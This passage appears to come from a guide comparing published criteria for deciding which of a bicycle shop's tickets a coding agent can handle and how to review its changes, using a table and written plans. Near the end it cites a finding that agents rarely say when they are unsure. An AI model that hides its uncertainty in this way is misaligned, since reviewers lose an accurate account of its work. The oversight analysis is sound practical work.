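- **Invoices:** "Let customers download the invoice for an order."
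- **Logouts:** "Customers get logged out while they compare parts."
- **Package:** "Update the image library. The old version has a published vulnerability."
- **Renaming:** "Call customers 'accounts' everywhere in the code."
- **Outage:** "Card payments have been failing since nine o'clock."

The length of a login session is in a general settings file, and the renaming affects 60 files, some of them in the login and payments folders. The table shows the result of applying four of the published criteria to each ticket.

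| Ticket | GitHub's list of subjects | Pan's review by folder | Anthropic's conditions for routine work | Number of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Keep: personal data | Ordinary review | Not routine: no test covers refusals | 2, low risk |
| Logouts | Keep, if someone notices that it concerns login | Ordinary review | Not routine: affects every customer | 1, low risk |
| Package | Keep as security work, or delegate as an upgrade | Lightest review | Routine, if tests cover photographs | 2, low risk |
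| Renaming | Unclear: a large change, but also routine upkeep | Full review | Not routine: a mistake could affect the whole shop | 60, high risk |
| Outage | Keep: production-critical | Full review | Not routine: a critical fix | 1, low risk |

The criteria disagree on every ticket. A person who understands the invoice and logout tickets would take more care with them than either the folder rule or the file count requires. The logout ticket is especially easy to misjudge because it looks like the bug fixes GitHub recommends as first tasks for its agent.

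The sources disagree most clearly about the package ticket. Pan would let the change through after the automated checks and one approval, since it mainly alters a list of exact versions. OWASP warns teams not to assume that routine-looking changes to such lists are harmless, and tells them to run an audit tool on them. But if the owner keeps the ticket for herself and doesn't get to it until Friday, the shop runs a library with a known flaw for four more days.

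In the renaming ticket, the file count and the folder rule are both reasons for caution, although the kernel guidelines exempt purely mechanical changes such as renaming variables. That exemption is reasonable if a dedicated tool changes every occurrence in the same way, but an agent that edits 60 files one at a time could miss some. In JavaScript, for example, reading a field that no longer exists gives "undefined", so after an incomplete renaming, an ownership check might compare two undefined values, find them equal and let the visitor in. A reviewer would have to spot the missed occurrence among hundreds of harmless lines.

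The outage is the only ticket that everyone except the file counter treats as sensitive, but their recommendations differ. GitHub would have a person make the repair. Anthropic's developers would work on it with the agent. Under the kernel's procedure, the agent would reproduce the problem and write a fix for a person to check and submit. Pan proposes a full team review for billing code, but the shop can't accept card payments during that review. The owner may reasonably restore the previous version first, which needs no new code, and have the repair reviewed afterwards.

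### Applying the rules to a plan

Part of the disagreement arises because the criteria apply at different times. A team can apply GitHub's list to a ticket before work starts. It can apply the folder rule and the file count only to a finished change, when the agent has already done the work and the team can decide only how carefully to review it.

A written plan lets the team apply all of them earlier. Anthropic's playbook has the agent write one before it edits any code, listing the files it will change, the order of the work and the tests that will prove the result. For the invoice ticket, the plan would show a new web address in the orders folder and a test that customers can download their own invoices. The owner could then see that no test checks whether a customer can download someone else's. Planning takes little effort for a ticket like this, and the owner can still decide to write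 the access check herself.

The finished change may differ from the plan, so a reviewer has to compare the two. Anthropic suggests an AI reviewer can do this during its normal review, and OWASP recommends automated checks that flag changes to files outside the requested scope.

The playbook also has the person who wants a feature write a short note, with the agent's help, before the plan. The sample note, for the insurance company's claims panel, ends with the open question "Do third-party loss adjusters need access too?" Someone has to settle that question or carry it forward when the specification is written. In the bicycle shop, the equivalent question might be whether a cycling club's treasurer can download invoices for the club's members. An unanswered question about access is a better warning than the ticket's subject or the number of files, but somebody has to think to ask it, and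 Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely say when they are unsure.
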